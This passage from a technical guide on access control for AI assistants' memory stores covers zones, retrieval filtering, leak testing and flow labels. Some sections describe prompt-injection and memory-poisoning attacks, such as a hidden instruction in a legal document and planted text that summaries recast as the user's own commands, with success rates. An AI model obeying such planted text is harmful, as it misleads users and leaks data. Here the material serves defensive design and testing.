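Ten sensitive items land in open zones, and 294 harmless ones are locked away from the people who need them. Only 190 of the 484 items in PAYROLL, or 39%, belong there. In general, if p is the share of items that belong in a zone, c the share of those that the classifier catches and f the share of other items that it wrongly flags, the share of the zone's contents that belongs there is

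pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

Because p is only 2%, even a low f fills the zone with wrongly flagged items. For 90% of PAYROLL's contents to belong there, the firm would have to cut f from 3% to about 0.2%.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this classifier. It files 97% of items correctly, but a program that never put anything in PAYROLL would score 98%. The errors are also more than an inconvenience, because PAYROLL holds the figures the firm uses to pay wages, and it now contains 294 unrelated items, some possibly written by strangers.

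The firm can reduce both errors by using the channel first. Suppose the accounting program supplies 180 of the 200 payroll items. Code can file those without a classifier, and if the classifier's rates stay the same, it misses only one of the other 20. It still flags 313 items, only 19 of which belong in PAYROLL, so flagged items should go to a holding area for review rather than straight into the zone.

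Items that the classifier cannot place with confidence should go to the same holding area, where only the writer can read them and nothing may flow out. This default is somewhat inconvenient, since colleagues cannot use a harmless item until someone releases it. It also does not catch items that the classifier assigns to the wrong zone with high confidence. To address those, the firm can lower the threshold for flagging an item, but it will then have more items to review.

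### Two purposes, or a new one

Some items are hard to place because they belong in more than one zone. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks whether bad weather has delayed their package. Information about the package is private to the customer, but the weather is public knowledge. Splitting the message into two facts solves this because each fact can have its own label.

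An employee of the software firm might write in chat that they will be on unpaid leave from 15 to 19 March. Colleagues planning a code review need the dates, and the office manager needs to know about the lost pay. The assistant cannot store either fact where it is needed, because chat tasks may write only to CHAT. The firm could instead provide a leave form whose program may write to both zones, storing the dates in CODE and the pay status in PAYROLL.

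Some items can't be divided cleanly between zones. For example, a contractor's timesheet lists hours by feature, which both the developers and payroll need. If each zone had its own copy, the two would disagree whenever someone corrected only one. It is usually safer to keep one copy in the stricter zone and release specified details, such as the total hours for each feature.

An item's purpose can also change after it is stored. A developer might invent pay bands to test the wage software, and the firm might later adopt them as its real ones. The application should then save a new version under PAYROLL and close the old one to developers. Zep similarly lets an application change an item's metadata so that later searches exclude it. This can't undo earlier reads by developers, however, and summaries based on the old version may still contain the figures. Ding and colleagues find that systems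 rarely re-examine such derived items after an update. A provenance record at least lets the firm find them.

An item can be closed immediately, but opening it to more readers requires an authorised decision. Ding and colleagues make this a general rule, under which an item's scope may narrow but never widen silently.

### Everything enters as data

The holding area limits who can read an unplaced item. A similar default can limit what an item is allowed to make the model do. Phan, in *Divided Focus* (2026), proposes this under the name default-deny triage. The design has three tiers:

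- L1, the command space, is the only tier whose text the model treats as instructions.
- L2, active data, holds material in current use, such as the model's own summaries and facts it has kept.
- L3, reference storage, holds raw documents, web pages and tool results. The system deletes its contents when they go unused for long enough.

In the strictest version, all incoming text starts in L3, including the user's own messages. The protocol that carries the text has markers, separate from the text itself, that identify the user's messages and the system's instructions as candidates for L1. Each candidate then has to pass two gates. At the first, the model reads the candidate to judge whether it is trustworthy, without following any instructions in it. At the second, the model summarises the candidate, and only the summary enters L1. The original stays in L3 in case the exact wording is needed.

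In Phan's example, a lawyer uploads a document from opposing counsel and asks for an analysis. The document contains a hidden instruction to leave out paragraph 12, which concerns what the defendant knew. The lawyer's request has the right marker, so it moves up to L1. The document has no marker and stays in L3, so the model should treat the hidden instruction as part of the evidence.

Zones are still needed alongside the tiers, because a salary and an advertisement would both begin in L3, though very different people should see them. In the stored record above, the permitted use corresponds to Phan's tiers, and the zone and readers are separate fields.

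*Divided Focus* is a proposal that Phan has not implemented. It requires a model that processes commands and data along separate paths, and current models do not. An application can already sort text by source before each call, but Phan accepts that this alone does not provide the full protection.

### Whether a summary can act as a gate

Phan expects a summary to preserve a user's legitimate intent but lose the exact wording that an injected instruction depends on. The Relecloud prompt did not depend on exact wording, and a summary that recommended Relecloud would do the same damage as the original. The prompt also arrived through the user's own input box, so it would have the user's marker. Phan concedes that harmful meaning can survive a summary, and that separating commands from data does not stop false statements that look like facts.

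When a conversation outgrows the context window, a coding agent replaces it with a summary and continues from that. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested this step in nine agents by planting text in material they read. Five turn the whole conversation into plain text before summarising it, so only words in the text show who wrote what. In these, the summary recorded the planted text as the user's own instruction in 87–100% of trials. The other four keep the sender of each message in a separate field, and the attack never succeeded against them.

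The summariser in the five vulnerable agents accurately summarised what it was given, but the program had already discarded the true source. Telling the model to ignore injected instructions stopped only 13–25% of the attacks. A check in ordinary code, which compared what the summary attributed to the user with the user's actual messages, caught 77% of them and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content. These results don't test Phan's full design, which has a first gate and keeps its markers outside the text. They do show that a summary alone is a poor safeguard, and that the application should record the source before a model rewrites anything.

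A summary can also omit things it should keep. In *Governance Decay* (2026), text aimed at the summarising step caused the summary to omit safety rules. One model, GLM-5.1, never broke the rules after ordinary summarising but broke them in 22% of cases under this attack.

### Planted text in long-term memory

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants text in an agent's long-term memory. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides a successful attack into three stages: the system saves the planted content, retrieves it for a later request, and acts on it. The system may save the content in different words, so a search for known phrases can miss it.

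The technique has spread beyond laboratories. Dash and colleagues cite incidents from 2025 involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft traced the promotional links it found to free, ready-made tools whose makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems by planting one text in a tool result and following it through later tasks. The final column shows the effect after the researchers tuned the text to each system.

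| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Affected after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Mem0 stored the text least often, possibly because it uses a model to extract facts before saving, but it still stored the text in most runs. Graphiti stored the text almost every time but retrieved it far less often, because its searches return facts about relationships rather than the full original.

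These figures come from agents that began with empty memories. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the planted text affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in Letta. Even so, 45% of Memora's runs contained at least one affected task. In another test, agents used a single memory while alternating between office work, travel, banking and messaging. In four of the five systems, text planted for one kind of work also influenced other kinds. Separate zones might have prevented some of this, but Yang and colleagues did not test them.

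Agents that save more freely also seem more likely to store planted text. Dash and colleagues found that planted text entered memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes Agent, which saves more readily. The gap was widest for false statements that contained no instruction, at 8% and 65%. The two agents differ in other ways and the researchers used only one model, so the results only modestly support narrow write rules.

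Scanning the text catches only some planted texts. The best of four existing injection detectors caught 68% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of the planted texts with obvious signs of an attack, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary information. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), none of the defences stopped the planted text from entering memory, because none intercepted the save operation. The agent later retrieved the planted rule in all 2,160 runs where it could still use its memory.

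A write check would intercept that operation, but it can only enforce the rules it has. In the four-zone assistant, if the office manager asked a payroll task to record an email forged in the accountant's name, the check would allow it because the writer, the task and the zone would all be correct. The record would still be labelled "outside email, unconfirmed", and the false salary would stay in quarantine unless the office manager approved it without checking.

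## Checking reads and testing every path

The pay rise now has a correct label in PAYROLL, but the label protects it only if every program that returns stored items checks it. A store usually has several such programs, which search, open items by identifier, export data, or reuse earlier results. An error in any of them can expose an item even if the others check its label correctly.

### Relevance and permission

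Most context stores search by similarity. A program turns each item into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same with the question and returns the items whose vectors are closest to the question's. If a developer at the software firm asks what employee 114 earns, the best match is the payroll record. Improving the search makes it more likely to return that record to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

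Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, add the missing condition. For a question q and a user u, a search should return

{d : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit},

where d is a document, θ is the lowest acceptable relevance and P is the access policy. They tested this with three invented tenants, meaning groups that share a system but must not see each other's data. When a member of one tenant searched for another's documents, 98–100% of the searches without the policy returned at least one forbidden passage. With the policy, none did, and the check added about 19 milliseconds to a request that took the model several seconds to answer.

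The policy also withstood 90 prompt injections, because the search program applied it regardless of the prompt's wording. However, the check has to run on the server, because a modified copy of the application can skip any check that runs on the user's side.

### Retrieval in five steps

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe a longer sequence for stores that many agents share. Suppose that in January 2027 a payroll task asks for employee 114's monthly pay:

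1. **Candidates.** A similarity search finds the old figure of €3,200, the new figure of €3,400 and a chat message in which the employee complains about their salary.
2. **Policy filter.** The policy checker removes the chat message, because payroll tasks may write to CHAT but not read it.
3. **Time resolution.** The new figure replaces the old one.
4. **Provenance.** The program attaches the source, which is the accountant's email.
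5. **Ranking.** The program orders whatever remains and delivers it.

The filter runs before time resolution, so a requester who is allowed to read only the older version of an item could receive it as if it were current. When the new version of an item moves to a stricter zone, the application should therefore close the old version too.

Time resolution also depends on the new version having reached the store. The researchers implemented the sequence in MemClaw, a commercial memory service since renamed Caura. MemClaw rejects new text that closely resembles an existing item, such as a salary record that differs from the stored one by a single digit. In a test with contradictory facts, this duplicate check rejected 206 of 400 writes, though some were exact duplicates that the test itself had generated. In all 90 cases where MemClaw accepted both versions, it marked the older one as outdated.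 In a test of provenance, the researchers could trace all 50 chains of four linked items back to the correct writers.

### The soundness condition

MemClaw's scopes are nested. An agent belongs to a fleet, which is a group of cooperating agents, and the fleet belongs to a tenant. Margalit and colleagues call a retrieval scope-sound when, in slightly simplified notation,

i ∈ r ⟹ auth(a, s(i), G).

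Here a is the requesting agent, r is the set of items it receives, s(i) is the scope of item i, and G is the set of access rules. An agent receives an item only if the rules entitle that agent to the item's full scope. A program that checks the tenant but not the fleet checks only part of the scope. The condition applies to every way of retrieving an item, including those that don't use search.

It works in one direction only, so a store that never returns anything is perfectly sound. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) makes the same point about tests: if testers send only forbidden requests, they cannot distinguish a selective system from one that refuses everything. Testers therefore need two rates:

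leak rate = forbidden requests that return the item / all forbidden requests,

miss rate = permitted requests that fail to return it / all permitted requests.

Correctly refusing a read can still mislead an agent. Caura.AI, the company behind MemClaw, gives an example in *Why Prompt-Level Data Separation Isn’t Enough for Multi-Agent Systems*. A sales agent looks up a customer whose deal is about to close. The legal team has put a hold on the account, but the sales agent cannot read the legal partition and finds nothing. The sales agent should conclude only that its own partitions contain no hold, and ask the legal agent whether one exists.

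### Filtering before or after ranking

Suppose a developer asks the assistant why the wage software rounds overtime incorrectly. The search ranks the whole store and takes the top 20 items. Eighteen are payroll records, which often mention overtime, and two are notes in CODE. If the filter runs after ranking, it removes the 18 records and the developer gets only two notes, even if CODE holds another 30 useful ones ranked below 20th place. Filtering before ranking excludes the payroll records from the search, so the developer gets the best 20 of the 32 notes.

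Neither method leaks anything to the developer here, so both would score the same on a test that counted only leaks. The usual remedy for late filtering is to fetch extra results. If a share p of the ranked items is permitted, the program has to fetch about k/p items to deliver k permitted ones. Here p is 10%, so delivering 20 notes takes about 200 results. However, p isn't known in advance, and it is lowest when a forbidden zone holds most of the material on the topic.

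*Scoped docs search starvation* (openclaw-mem, 2026) describes this problem in a memory extension for OpenClaw. Some searches within one project missed documents that were stored and labelled correctly, because the extension took the top few results from all projects and only then discarded those from the wrong ones. As a first fix, the developers made the extension fetch more results before filtering. They plan to move the filter into the search query and keep the later check as a backup.

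Arceo and Narsing measured the loss when late filtering was applied to five times as many results as they needed. Nothing leaked, but the share of relevant documents among the first five results fell from 100% in a store of 100 passages to 10% with 1,000 and 0.2% with 50,000. The share was exactly inversely proportional to the number of passages, which may be a result of the synthetic data, so the direction of the effect is more dependable than its size.

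Late filtering also leaves less room for error, because the search program has already handled the forbidden text and a bug can send it straight to the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three patterns:

| Pattern | How it works | Main weakness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata filtering | The store checks each item's access data during the search | A policy change may require new data on every item | Adequate if the access data is reliable |
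| Namespace separation | Restricted items have their own partition | Shared items need copies | Strong for the most sensitive items |
| Post-retrieval filtering | The application discards forbidden results afterwards | The store has already served them | Insufficient alone |

In *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), a bug in an application's own filter leaked data in 2 of 1,000 queries, while filtering inside the database leaked none. Espiritu and Cash found in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) that databases that search everything and then hide forbidden results can still reveal hidden data indirectly, for example through response times.

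Early filtering has drawbacks too. Large vector indexes save time by moving from one item to its near neighbours instead of comparing the question with every item. If the filter excludes most of those neighbours, the search may stop before it reaches the permitted items. A separate index for each role avoids this, but *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) points out that an item shared by several roles then needs a copy in each of their indexes. The paper recommends partitions for narrow searches and a filtered common index for broad ones. The software firm could give PAYROLL its own index without copying anything, since only payroll tasks read it. CHAT would need either a filter or a separate index for each employee.

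Caura.AI describes a database that applies the fleet filter before it scores any items, although the five-step sequence begins with candidates and so appears to filter later. The filter makes exceptions for items visible to the whole organisation and items without a fleet label, so an agent that omits the label makes its item readable across the tenant. In the self-hosted version, the filter also accepts whatever list of fleets the agent supplies, while the managed service checks the list against the agent's credentials.

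### Attribute-based policies in Zep

An attribute-based policy grants or denies access based on the properties of the requester, the item and the action, so nobody has to list the readers of each item. Zep offers such policies to enterprise customers. According to Zep's *Agent access*, an administrator attaches policies to the key an agent logs in with, and Zep evaluates each request in two layers. The action layer determines whether the agent may perform the operation at all, such as searching or deleting. If it may, the attribute layer removes any results the agent may not see.

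A key starts either with full access, and policies remove permissions, or with none, and policies add them. A rule that denies access overrides one that grants it. Ryan (2026), in *Securing Agent Memory with ABAC*, recommends starting agents with no access. An agent that browses the web may encounter a prompt injection, and a key with limited permissions limits what the attacker can extract.

Zep derives facts and summaries from the messages and documents that an application supplies. According to Zep's *Episode metadata projection*, each derived item carries the combined labels of all its sources. By default, a policy matches only if the item's labels are exactly those that the rule requires, but administrators can switch to containment, under which extra labels do not matter. If the firm labelled its items by zone, a rule that grants access to PAYROLL would work like this:

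| Sources of the item | Labels | Exact matching | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payroll record | {PAYROLL} | Visible | Visible |
| A payroll record and a chat | {PAYROLL, CHAT} | Hidden | Visible |
| A chat | {CHAT} | Hidden | Hidden |
| An unlabelled document | {} | Hidden | Hidden |

Exact matching is the safer default because, with containment, a rule that grants access to CHAT would also reveal a summary based partly on payroll records. But exact matching makes broad access awkward to grant. An agent entitled to both zones needs separate rules for {PAYROLL}, {CHAT} and {PAYROLL, CHAT}, and an agent entitled to n zones needs 2ⁿ − 1 rules, or 15 for four zones.

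An administrator can avoid this by granting all reads and using containment to deny each zone that the agent is not allowed to read. This has the same effect as the military rule that a reader needs access to every compartment on a document. But the agent can then read unlabelled items and new zones until someone closes them.

A developer could easily miss that a narrow read rule has no effect alongside a general read permission, because either one is enough to admit an item. Zep's search function also has an ordinary metadata filter, which accepts an item if just one of its sources matches, so using it in place of a policy would let mixed summaries through.

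Zep filters during the read, so a request for 20 results returns up to 20 that the agent is allowed to see. If an agent requests a hidden item by its identifier, Zep returns a "not found" response, so the agent cannot tell whether the item exists. Zep's policies cover only what an agent can read or change in Zep. According to Zep's *Governance*, the application must separately control actions elsewhere, such as sending an email.

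### Search arguments that do not work as expected

A search function may accept an argument that looks like an access control and then ignore it. The database company Neo4j publishes a memory library for agents, with a message search that takes a session identifier. Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing* warns that, over direct database connections, the search does not use that identifier to limit results to one conversation. It also advises against filtering a short page of results afterwards as a fix, since that can miss relevant messages and does not create an access boundary.

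Sample code in Neo4j's *Meet Lenny’s Memory* passes a session identifier to this search. A developer who copied it could reasonably assume that the search covered only one conversation, and casual testing might support that assumption. If one test conversation is about cooking and the other is about tax, a question about recipes returns only cooking messages even without a filter. Neo4j's *Associate memory with users and select scoped reads* therefore recommends testing with messages from another session that match the query closely enough to rank highly.

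A search can also miss records it should return. Mem0 can label a memory with a user and an agent, but its default extraction never fills in both fields on the same record. A search that requires both therefore finds none of those records. This error leaks no data, and only a test of permitted requests would reveal it.

### What the MemClaw tests found

On 30 May 2026, Margalit and colleagues tested the live MemClaw service with ArgusFleet, a test program they wrote. Caura.AI runs the service and employs three of the five authors, so this is a company's evaluation of its own product. The researchers acknowledge this and published the test program and its logs.

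The test used four fleets of six agents within one tenant. One agent in each fleet stored two secrets, one for the whole fleet and one for itself. Each secret contained a canary token, a unique string that shows up in the results if the secret leaks. All 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets, using each secret's own wording as the query, which made 192 probes. The rules permitted 28 of these and prohibited the other 164. The permitted probes were 24 in which agents searched for their own fleet's shared secret and four in which agents searched for private secrets they had stored themselves.

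| Test | Forbidden probes that succeeded | Permitted probes that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 72 of 164 (43.9%) | 4 of 28 (14.3%) |
| Fetch by identifier, tenant-wide key | 164 of 164, but the key was entitled to all of them | 0 of 28 |
| Fetch by identifier, low-trust agent keys, after the fix | 0 of 36 | 0 of 12 |

All 164 "forbidden" requests succeeded because they used a tenant-wide key, which MemClaw allows to read everything in the tenant. The plan labelled each request "forbidden" based on the agent it represented, but the key didn't identify any agent. With that key as the requester a, auth(a, s(i), G) is true for every item, so the soundness condition holds. The result does show that such a key is too powerful to give to an individual agent.

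A smaller test with agent keys revealed the actual flaw. MemClaw gives each agent a trust level, and reading another fleet's items requires level 2. In the test, an agent at level 1 fetched one. The service had correctly identified the agent, but the code that returned the item checked only the tenant, not the fleet, the agent or the trust level.

The company fixed the code, and the researchers tested it again the next day. Level-1 agents failed in all 36 attempts to read other fleets' items, and level-2 agents succeeded in all 36 of theirs. The successes matter because a service that had stopped returning any items would also have blocked the level-1 agents.

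The search probes also used the tenant-wide key, but each one specified the agent's fleet and asked for results from that fleet. The 43.9% for search therefore measures how often the requested filter failed, not how often an agent exceeded the rights of its own key. Twenty of the forbidden probes were for private secrets belonging to another agent in the same fleet, which a fleet filter alone could not have hidden. Even if all 20 leaked, at least 52 leaks crossed from one fleet to another.

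A separate test of the same service found no leaks. One agent stored 40 facts for its fleet, and two agents outside the fleet each searched once for every fact, for a total of 80 probes. Three agents within the fleet found the facts in 117 of 120 cases. This test used one writer and only fleet-wide facts, whereas the earlier one had four writers and included private secrets.

The researchers do not reconcile the two results. In the first test, other fleets' agents sent 72 probes for fleet secrets and 72 for private ones, and there were 72 leaks. Perhaps all 72 leaks came from the probes for private secrets, which would fit the second test, but the paper gives only the total.

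The company's own summary, MemClaw's *AI memory is a distributed-systems problem* (2026), highlights the zero and states that search enforced the full access rule, but omits the 43.9%.

### A test for every path

MemClaw's worst access flaw was in direct fetching. OpenClaw had the reverse problem, since versions before 2026.4.29 skipped the session check when searching shared memory, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-53844* (2026). A test should therefore begin with a list of every path by which stored text can leave. For the software firm's payroll records, the list could look like this:

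| Path | Probe | What counts as a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A developer's task searches for the canary's exact wording, then a paraphrase | The canary appears in the results |
| Direct fetch | The same task requests the canary by its identifier | The item, or an error confirming that it exists |
| Export | A developer exports everything available to them | The file contains the canary |
| Cache | The office manager asks a question, then a developer asks the same one | The developer receives the office manager's results |
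| Summary | A developer opens summaries written after the canary was stored | The canary's content appears in any wording |
| Log | A developer reads the application's error and activity logs | The canary's content appears |

The list should also cover items in unusual states. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026), a study of more than 100 reports from security researchers, found cases in which a system protected ordinary records but not archived, deleted or transferred ones. Deleted text can also remain in the search index. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which such text was recoverable until someone rebuilt the index.

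Each canary needs a random token and an invented fact, such as a bonus for a project that doesn't exist. The token makes exact copies easy to find, but a summary may drop it and keep the fact. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a guard eliminated long word-for-word copying, but an attacker with three queries still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. The firm should plant canaries in every zone and make some resemble items that developers legitimately search for.

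Before sending any forbidden probes, the tester should confirm that an authorised task can find the canary. If the store has not finished indexing it, every forbidden search will miss it, and the test will appear to pass even if the access controls are broken. The tester can then send the probes in pairs that differ only in permission. For example, the office manager's payroll task and a developer's coding task would send the same query for the same canary, and only the first should receive it.

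The tester searches for canaries in both the text that the application assembles for the context window and the model's answer. A model may receive a salary and leave it out of one answer, then repeat it in the next, so *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) scores the assembled text. The tester calculates the leak rate and the miss rate separately for each path, since a combined figure could hide an unprotected export among thousands of clean searches.

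### How many probes are enough

A test with no leaks does not prove a leak rate of zero. Margalit and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of true rates that fits a sample. When n probes produce no leaks, the upper end of the 95% interval is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

For 80 probes this is 3.84 / 83.84, or 4.6%. The service could leak in one of every 22 such searches and still produce that result. To find the number of probes needed for a limit u, the formula becomes

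n = z²(1 − u) / u.

For a limit of 1%, n is 3.84 × 99, or about 380.

| Probes without a leak | Upper limit on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 36 | 9.6% |
| 80 | 4.6% |
| 380 | 1.0% |
| 1,920 | 0.2% |

The filter bug described in *Beyond Similarity Search* leaked in 0.2% of queries. At that rate, a test with 80 probes would miss the bug 85% of the time, and one with 380 would miss it 47% of the time.

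The calculation assumes that the probes are independent and resemble real requests. Eighty searches for one writer's facts by the same two readers are a narrow sample, and an attacker would look for the requests most likely to succeed. If the export program lacks a check, every forbidden export will succeed, and no number of searches will reveal that. The firm therefore needs about 380 forbidden probes for each path, with different writers, readers, zones and wordings. At MemClaw's limit of 100 searches a minute, the search probes would take about four minutes.

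A test needs a similar number of permitted probes. MemClaw's 14.3% miss rate came from only 28 permitted probes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5.7% to 31.5%.

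## Moving information between zones

The software firm's outflow lists are still empty, so a payroll task that can read employee 114's record cannot send that employee even a payslip notice. The firm has to decide which flows to allow and in what form.

### The matrix for the four-zone assistant

For each pair of zones, the firm can choose one of four decisions:

- Refuse the flow.
- Allow a reference. The destination stores a pointer, the item stays in its own zone, and the policy checker applies that zone's read rules whenever a task follows the pointer.
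- Allow a redacted or summarised form.
- Allow a copy, with its label attached.

| From | To CHAT | To CODE | To PAYROLL | To WEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAT | – | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| CODE | Refuse | – | Refuse | Refuse |
| PAYROLL | Redacted form: a notice without figures, to the employee concerned | Refuse | – | Refuse |
| WEB | Copy: passages with their source | Reference: a link to the stored page | Refuse | – |

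A reference works well for moving information from WEB to CODE because coding tasks can read both zones. A developer's note in CODE can refer to a page of library documentation that stays in WEB. If the firm later finds that someone has tampered with the page, it can disable every reference to it by closing that one page.

Chat tasks cannot read WEB, so they could not follow a pointer from CHAT to a page stored there. Copying the page into CHAT does little harm, since the page is public and the label still marks it as outside text that may serve as evidence but never as an instruction. Payslip notices need the redacted form. Ordinary code can fill in the month in a fixed sentence, "Your January payslip is ready", so no model has to decide what to leave out.

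Links can also leak information. A link titled "Dismissal pay, employee 114" reveals the dismissal to people who can't open it, so links should use neutral identifiers such as PAY-2041.

### Who approves a flow, for how long, and what to log

A flow can leak a secret from the source zone or bring false information into the destination, so it makes sense to give each zone an owner and require both owners' approval for a new entry in the matrix. The office manager would own PAYROLL, and the lead developer would own CODE. For web pages entering CODE, only the lead developer's approval matters much, because the pages are public. The model that would move the information should have no part in the approval.

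Some flows are too rare for a standing rule. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that intercepts an assistant's outgoing messages and file changes. To share a protected record, the assistant submits a request naming the record, the recipient, the purpose and the channel. FlowSeal consults the record's owner only when its code determines that the release needs a decision. This matters because people who face constant approval requests tend to stop reading them.

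A one-off approval should cover one version of one item and expire after use. A standing rule should have a review date. Withdrawing permission lets the checker refuse a reference from then on, but it can't recall a copy that someone has already read. This is a good reason to prefer references where they work.

For a payslip notice, the log would record the task and the person it was done for, the item's identifier and version, the two zones, the form in which the item was released, the rule or approver, and the time. It should also record refusals, since a run of them may point to an attack or to a flow that people need and the firm forgot to allow. It should leave out the content, because payroll data can leak through logs. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) uses an append-only log for agent memory, in which deleting an entry adds a marker and leaves the original log record in place, so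 nobody can quietly remove the evidence of a bad transfer.

### What a derived item inherits

Copies and references keep the label of the original. A summary is a new item, and it needs a label of its own. If the application makes item d from sources s₁ to sₖ, the cautious rule is

readers(d) = readers(s₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(sₖ),

purposes(d) = purposes(s₁) ∩ … ∩ purposes(sₖ),

trust(d) = min{trust(s₁), …, trust(sₖ)}.

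Suppose a coding task summarises a design note from CODE together with a web page. The page is public, so the firm lets tasks use it for any purpose.

| | Design note | Web page | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Coding tasks, for developers | Research tasks and coding tasks | Coding tasks, for developers |
| Purposes | Writing and reviewing software | Any | Writing and reviewing software |
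| Trust | Written by staff | Unknown website | Unknown website |

A summary that combines a restricted note with an unreliable page is itself both restricted and unreliable. FlowSeal applies this principle to confidentiality by requiring authorisation for both records before a summary of them can leave. *SPA* (2026) applies it to everything a model writes, so rewording an attacker's text cannot raise its trust level.

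### A summary that nobody may read

The firm's owner wants to know what each software feature costs in wages. The office manager and the lead developer give a costing program one-off permission to read working hours from CODE and pay from PAYROLL. The program writes in a one-line summary that the overtime feature cost €1,700 in January.

The hours may be used only to write and review software, and the pay records only to calculate and pay wages. These purposes don't overlap, so the summary has no permitted purpose. It also has no permitted readers, because coding tasks for developers and payroll tasks for the office manager don't overlap, so the owner can't see the answer the program produced.

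This is an extreme case of label creep, in which restrictions spread to derived items, usually gradually, until little can be used. Suppose the third step of a 20-step job reads a salary. If one task does everything and keeps its history, steps 3 to 20, or 90% of the job, all carry the payroll restriction. If no later step needs the salary, the firm can run step 3 as a separate task and restrict only that task.

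Gregory, Domico and colleagues studied this effect in a simulation without a language model (*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). They generated 1,000 random jobs of 20 tool calls each and divided the calls among several agents. An agent that received or relayed a sensitive result kept the sensitive label from then on. They measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that carried the label, which overstates the loss if a policy would have allowed some of those calls anyway.

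The arrangement of the agents affected how many calls were labelled. With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing messages through a central coordinator labelled about 5 percentage points more calls than an ideal layout in which agents communicated only with those whose results they needed, because the coordinator collected labels from everything it relayed. Using more agents reduced the spread of labels, and so did giving the sensitive tools to a few of them. Even the ideal layout left many calls labelled, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design has to be combined with some way of removing labels.

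Reclassification is an authorised decision that a derived item need not carry all the restrictions of its sources. For the costing summary, the obvious rule would be to release totals and withhold individual salaries. That rule fails here. If employee 114 alone built the feature and spent half of January on it, any developer who knows this can calculate

€1,700 / 0.5 = €3,400,

which is the employee's monthly pay. A safer rule might release a total only if it covers at least five people. Even then, two totals that differ by one person reveal that person's share, so the program also has to take earlier releases into account. The office manager could approve such a rule once and leave ordinary code to apply it.

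The firm could avoid the empty intersection by adding "costing" to the permitted purposes of both zones from the start and adding the owner's costing tasks to their readers. The summary would then inherit a purpose and a reader. However, every costing task could also read every salary record, whereas reclassification releases only the total.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of exception. "Declassification" releases selected sensitive information, and "endorsement" treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. A system should keep the two separate. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for agents in which endorsing a secret password leaves it just as secret. Endorsement also has no effect there if untrusted data determined whether the program reached that step, so a planted web page can't trigger its own endorsement.

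### Policy Zones at Meta

Meta's Policy Zones system has enforced purpose labels with inheritance and reclassification on a very large scale. It governs data pipelines, the chains of programs that move and process stored records. Although it was not designed for prompts, it shows what happens when thousands of engineers have to follow such rules.

Before Policy Zones, Meta relied on access lists and on checks written into individual programs. An access list grants or denies access to a whole dataset, so each dataset could serve only one purpose, and engineers had to physically separate data used for different purposes. This took a lot of work because Meta's products share code and data. According to a 2024 Meta engineering post, people also had to audit the checks repeatedly as the code changed.

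Policy Zones attaches annotations to the data instead. One of them, MESSAGING_DATA, marks information such as when a message arrived. According to a 2025 post by Meta, separate controls determine who may create an annotation, attach it to a dataset or remove it. The permitted purposes are in a central configuration, so an engineer who labels a dataset does not write its rules.

Suppose a daily job reads a log of message deliveries and counts how many messages each user sent. If the log is labeled MESSAGING_DATA, the table of counts must be too, because restrictions on downstream data have to be at least as strict as those on its source.

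Most of these jobs use SQL, the standard language for database queries. A parser identifies each query's inputs, outputs and transformations, and a policy service checks the resulting flow. If the flow is allowed, the service issues a cryptographically signed token describing the decision, and the job presents the token when it opens the data. A second service then makes the final check. That service used to receive "read table A" and "write table B" as separate requests, so it had no way to determine whether the contents of A would be written to B. The token links the two requests, and the signature prevents a job from forging an approval.

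When a flow breaks a rule, engineers have three remedies. Meta illustrates them with banana data, which programs may use for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. A web request reads the data and writes to two logs. If the first log serves a permitted purpose, engineers annotate it as banana data, and the restriction then also applies to data flowing out of that log. If the second log serves a purpose that isn't permitted, they block the flow by removing the write. The third remedy is to reclassify a flow in which the program touches banana data but neither uses it nor passes it on.

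Reclassification has its own safeguards, which vary by annotation. Acceptable grounds for it include human expert review and transformations that protect individuals, such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to statistics. An engineer whose job has failed can't reclassify the output simply by declaring it harmless.

A new rule could break products that depend on existing flows, so it starts in logging mode. The system reports violations but lets the data through while engineers apply the remedies. Engineers can also use tools to simulate an annotation's effect before applying it. Once the rule is enforced, Policy Zones blocks any remaining violations and any that new code introduces.

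According to the 2025 post, this part of Meta's systems covers millions of datasets, with tens of millions of flows checked each day and trillions of user consent checks each hour. Early versions were too slow for the busiest systems, but simpler rules and data structures later made the checks ten times more efficient. All of these accounts come from Meta and its staff. They show that the method can run at this scale, but they don't include leak rates or miss rates.

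### What Meta abandoned

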